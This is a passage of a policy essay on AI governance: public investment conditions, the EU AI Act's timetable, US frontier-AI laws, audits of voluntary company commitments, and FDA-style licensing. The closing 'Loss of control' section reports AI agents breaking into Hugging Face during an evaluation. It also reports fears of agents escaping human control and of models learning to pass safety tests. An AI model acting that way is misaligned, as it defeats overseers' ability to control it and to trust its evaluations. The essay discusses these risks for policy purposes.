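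In January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. According to Mazzucato and Valletti (2025), it includes a multibillion-pound public investment and £14 billion in commitments from technology firms. The government wants to multiply the AI computing power under public control by twenty by 2030, and to use AI to automate tasks and cut costs in public services. The British conditions in this table are hypothetical:

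| Type of condition | What the firm must do | How it could apply in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Make the resulting products or services available on fair and affordable terms | Suppliers let universities and hospitals use the computers at cost |
| Directionality | Work towards a social goal | Data centres run on clean power |
| Profit-sharing | Give the public royalties or shares | A firm that builds a profitable product on subsidised computers pays a royalty |
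| Reinvestment | Put profits back into research, training or similar uses | Suppliers spend part of their profits on training engineers |

The US has already set terms like these on a large scale. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered about $53 billion to strengthen the American semiconductor industry. Firms could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, a rule close to a reinvestment condition. Those with projects above $150 million had to share profits over a set threshold and provide childcare plans for their workers. Mazzucato would have gone further and put workers' representatives on company boards.

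It is harder to attach conditions to the £14 billion in Britain's plan, because that money belongs to the companies. But Mazzucato and Rodrik say governments can also attach conditions to public contracts, infrastructure and lighter regulation, and a company that wants to build data centres or sell to the health service may want several of these. Even the best-funded AI companies, which may not need grants, may still want the state as a customer. In the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024), Mazzucato puts public purchasing worldwide at about $13 trillion a year.

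Mazzucato and the economist Tommaso Valletti did not think Starmer's plan made good use of that position. They warned that AI was likely to do the opposite of benefiting everyone if governments remained "passive bystanders", and they called for innovation spread across many organisations. In the version of their article published by Arab News as *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), they said the government would have to move beyond its "unbalanced relationships" with the industry.

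Public ownership of the computers would help with this, but only up to a point. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) proposes a "gradient of publicness", which ranks AI projects by how open they are, who governs them and how well they fit public values. A state-owned data centre that rented its machines to the highest bidder would score badly on most of these criteria. A public owner can also use a system against the public, as the Dutch tax authority did.

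### The case against the entrepreneurial state

All of this assumes that officials can choose good projects and hold firms to the conditions on their funding. Critics of Mazzucato, including Alberto Mingardi, Deirdre McCloskey, Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, think that states choose badly and that the firms they fund capture them. The economist Veronique de Rugy (2015) similarly urged the US Congress to end all energy subsidies, including those for fossil fuels. She argued that officials lack the incentives of private investors, that subsidies put unsubsidised rivals at a disadvantage, and that the prospect of public money encourages lobbying.

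Mazzucato's own account of Tesla and Solyndra fits de Rugy's point about incentives. Officials took the blame for Solyndra and had little to gain from Tesla, so they had little reason to fight for a better warrant. De Rugy concludes that the government should stop making such investments, whereas Mazzucato would give it a stake in the companies that succeed. But the returns on that stake go to the treasury, and the official who negotiates it earns the same salary either way, so the incentive problem remains unless governments also change how they judge and reward their staff.

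De Rugy's point about rivals is especially awkward for Ramos and Mazzucato because they worry about concentration. If a government picks a willing partner that is already one of the largest AI companies, public money could make it even more dominant. A government could avoid this by favouring smaller partners or by ensuring that rivals can use whatever it pays for, which is one purpose of the access condition.

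Mazzucato answers the point about lobbying and capture at more length in her work with Rodrik. They argue that a state with no direction of its own may be easier to capture, because it tends to serve whatever business wants. Conditions, they say, create a "healthy tension" because firms have to agree to something in return for public money. They borrow the sociologist Peter Evans's idea of "embedded autonomy", which means that officials should be close enough to firms to know what is feasible and independent enough to refuse them. Without that independence, officials end up serving powerful private interests, but if they are too distant from firms they can only regulate from above.

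This kind of state could resist capture, but Mazzucato and Rodrik don't show that conditions work. They classify contracts from several countries and leave measuring their effects to later research. Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, notes that governments have sometimes caused inefficiency by picking winners, but he counts South Korea in the 1970s as a case where strict conditions worked.

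Other critics object to the conditions themselves. Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for holding back growth, say that terms like those in the CHIPS Act can discourage investment. Mazzucato concedes that too many conditions stifle enterprise, but replies that every contract has terms and that tough terms can push firms to innovate. She and Rodrik advise governments to set a clear goal and leave the method to the firm. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how many conditions are too many.

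Evans compared South Korea with India and Brazil and found that their formal policies differed less than the way officials dealt with firms over time. If he is right, copying another country's contracts isn't enough to produce good industrial policy. A government also needs officials who stay long enough to learn the industry and are willing to withhold public money when a firm breaks its promises.

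## Regulation in place of industry self-governance

Ramos and Mazzucato named two governments that seemed to be ending industry self-regulation. The Biden administration had proposed an AI Bill of Rights, and the EU was drafting a general framework for AI. The American document is no longer on the White House website. The European framework is now law, but the EU has postponed some of its most important rules.

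### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Its five principles were meant for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Such systems should be safe and effective and should not discriminate. People should have control over their data, know when a system is being used to assess them and why it produced its result, and be able to turn to a human when it goes wrong. The parents caught up in the Dutch benefits scandal lacked these last protections.

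The Blueprint stated that it was non-binding and did not represent government policy, so people could not enforce it in court as they normally can a bill of rights. Some of its ideas later gained force within the government. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on it, and in 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test and assess AI that affected people's rights. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His budget office still asks agencies to test "high-impact" systems, so a little of the Blueprint survives in the government's own use of AI. The Blueprint never bound private companies, so it did nothing to end self-regulation.

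### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few outright, including software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools. It also bans social scoring and, unlike UNESCO, defines the term. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted person. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not cover national security, where governments are most likely to want mass surveillance.

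"High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who receives welfare benefits, are legal under conditions. Developers must manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

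The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarises.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
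| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and full enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; machine-readable labels on AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules for high-risk systems are the most relevant to Ramos and Mazzucato's warning about welfare algorithms. The Dutch tax authority's model would probably have counted as high-risk, and the rules require an assessment of fundamental rights, a step the authority skipped. But a tax authority that introduced a similar model today would not have to meet these rules for another year, although data protection law would apply.

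According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the EU wanted technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement began. That is a fair reason to extend the deadlines, since companies would struggle to follow unfinished standards, but it is unlikely to be the only one. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the EU as turning from regulation towards promoting its own AI industry.

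In *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) defended the Act before any of this happened. They admitted that regulators had called the first draft, from April 2021, "future-proof" and then had to rewrite it in a hurry when ChatGPT appeared. But they argued that limits on uses such as biometric policing would stay relevant however the technology changed, and that more flexible tools could keep the details up to date. This is a good defence of the bans, because social scoring does the same harm whichever model produces the score. It works less well for general-purpose models, where lawmakers must regulate abilities nobody has seen yet.

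### American states, Congress and the White House

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

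CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. But each company writes its own framework. These laws usefully make self-governance visible and punish some breaches, but they leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the companies.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with support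 from both parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The White House has meanwhile relied on agreements with companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system for reviewing powerful models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to block a release. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety accord. Each is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December and should have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

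### Do companies keep their promises?

The White House had tried something similar in 2023, when companies promised to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 signatories had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

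The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

The worst result was for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but the lower figure is the one that fits their company scores.)

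These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, even though it may have good reason to say nothing. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

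The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. It does not compare promises with laws either, and Wang and colleagues say there is little evidence yet on which approach works better. Their firmest criticism is that the White House collected public promises without setting up a way to check them.

Outside reviewers can check a company's public statements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's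 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Self-governance produced a frank public criticism, which counts in its favour. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it and did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning much better than they could identify what it omitted.

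METR had far more access for its next assessment, but Anthropic had the power to redact the report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but without them outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

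Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR discloses some of those ties. In a letter to the US Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argues more generally that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

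### Licensing AI like medicines

Ramos had suggested a stronger check three years earlier, in *Governing GenAI for all and for good* (Ramos, 2023). She argues that companies should have to test AI for safety and trustworthiness before they put it on the market, as with any other major product. She also argues that governments should seriously consider independent agencies that assess and license AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These proposals are more definite than the 2022 article, which asks for "sound regulation" without saying much about what it would contain.

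A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA accepts its evidence, usually from trials on patients, that the drug is safe and works for a stated purpose. AI is harder to license this way because a general-purpose model has no single stated purpose. Ramos mentions a Microsoft proposal that partly deals with this problem. Under it, existing regulators would apply existing law to particular uses, such as banking, and a new licence would cover the most powerful models.

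Ramos also wants AI to be a "State – not a government – policy", meaning one that outlasts the government of the day. The fate of the Blueprint is a good argument for this, because an independent agency created by law is harder to remove than a document on a website.

Ramos then answers two common objections. One is that AI changes too fast and is too widespread to regulate, and that others would replace the large companies if they were held back. She replies that people said the same about chemical and biological weapons, and that regulation has "generally worked" for them. The comparison shows that governments can restrict a dangerous technology that many countries are able to develop, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

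The other objection is that governments lack the skill to regulate AI. Ramos agrees, and says this is why they should recruit and retrain staff now. This is sensible in the long run, but an agency that opened before hiring its experts would depend on the companies to explain their own products.

### Innovation and the largest firms

Opponents think such regulation would cost too much. A study from the European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025) calls for trusting innovation over bureaucracy and warns against burdening innovators with complex compliance requirements. The Carnegie Endowment reports a related worry that the EU's attachment to rules may drive away the investment and talent it needs.

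Complying with rules costs money, and the burden is heavier for a startup with ten employees than for Google. But the AI Act can't explain why Europe fell behind, because the United States and China dominated private AI investment before the Act existed. Ramos claims that good regulation is good for good businesses, but her evidence is weak. She cites a finding that companies tend to earn higher returns after their social responsibility scores improve, which may mean that successful companies can afford to behave better.

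A licence could also protect the largest firms from competition. It is a little suspicious that Microsoft proposed one and that OpenAI, as CSIS recalls, openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The White House's review system shows how such an advantage could arise, since a small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't read. The administration settled the details in August 2026 but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the details, while open-source developers were mostly left out.

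This is an argument against secret rules more than against regulation, since all developers could read the same public law. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as New York did with its revenue threshold. And fewer rules would not necessarily mean more competition. In the Arab News version of their article, Mazzucato and Valletti say Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold 67% of the cloud computing market, and they call computing power the main bottleneck in AI development. A startup that faced no regulation would probably still have to rent its computers from one of the three.

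### Loss of control

Some critics think Ramos and Mazzucato worry too little. The dangers in the 2022 article are mostly harmful uses of AI, such as discriminating against the poor or spying on dissidents, but a growing number of researchers fear that people could lose control of AI systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, with aims of their own that people cannot effectively restrain. He thinks humanity may not survive this, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

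Mazzucato and Ramos come closest to this when they cite developers' surprise at their own systems as a reason that intervening late might fail. They do not discuss Benton's fear, but it is an extreme case of the same argument, so their reasoning can accommodate it. Mazzucato's wider theory also offers a reply, because if governments should choose the direction of innovation, they can presumably delay some kinds of AI or rule them out. But she and Ramos also want governments to develop AI themselves, which may make governments less willing to slow down.

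In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many researchers called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Ramos rejected the idea. "We do not need a pause", she wrote, arguing that governments should redouble their efforts and apply the UNESCO Recommendation at once. She said the Recommendation provided the necessary guarantees for the most advanced models. That claim is too strong, because the Recommendation is voluntary and contains no test that such a model would have to pass.

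A slowdown has since gained support within the industry. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and several researchers and company leaders now want to slow AI development soon. One reason is a series of incidents in 2026, including one in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The pre-release testing Ramos proposed would not have prevented this, because the harm began during a test.

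Her proposal for a licence is a better answer, but it depends on reliable tests. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good results on existing tests may only mean that training has taught a model to pass them. The FDA can turn down a drug because it knows what a convincing trial looks like. Without a similar standard, an AI agency would have to approve powerful models on trust or refuse them until someone invented a reliable test. Refusing them would amount to a pause on releases, though companies could keep training models and using them internally unless the law covered that too.
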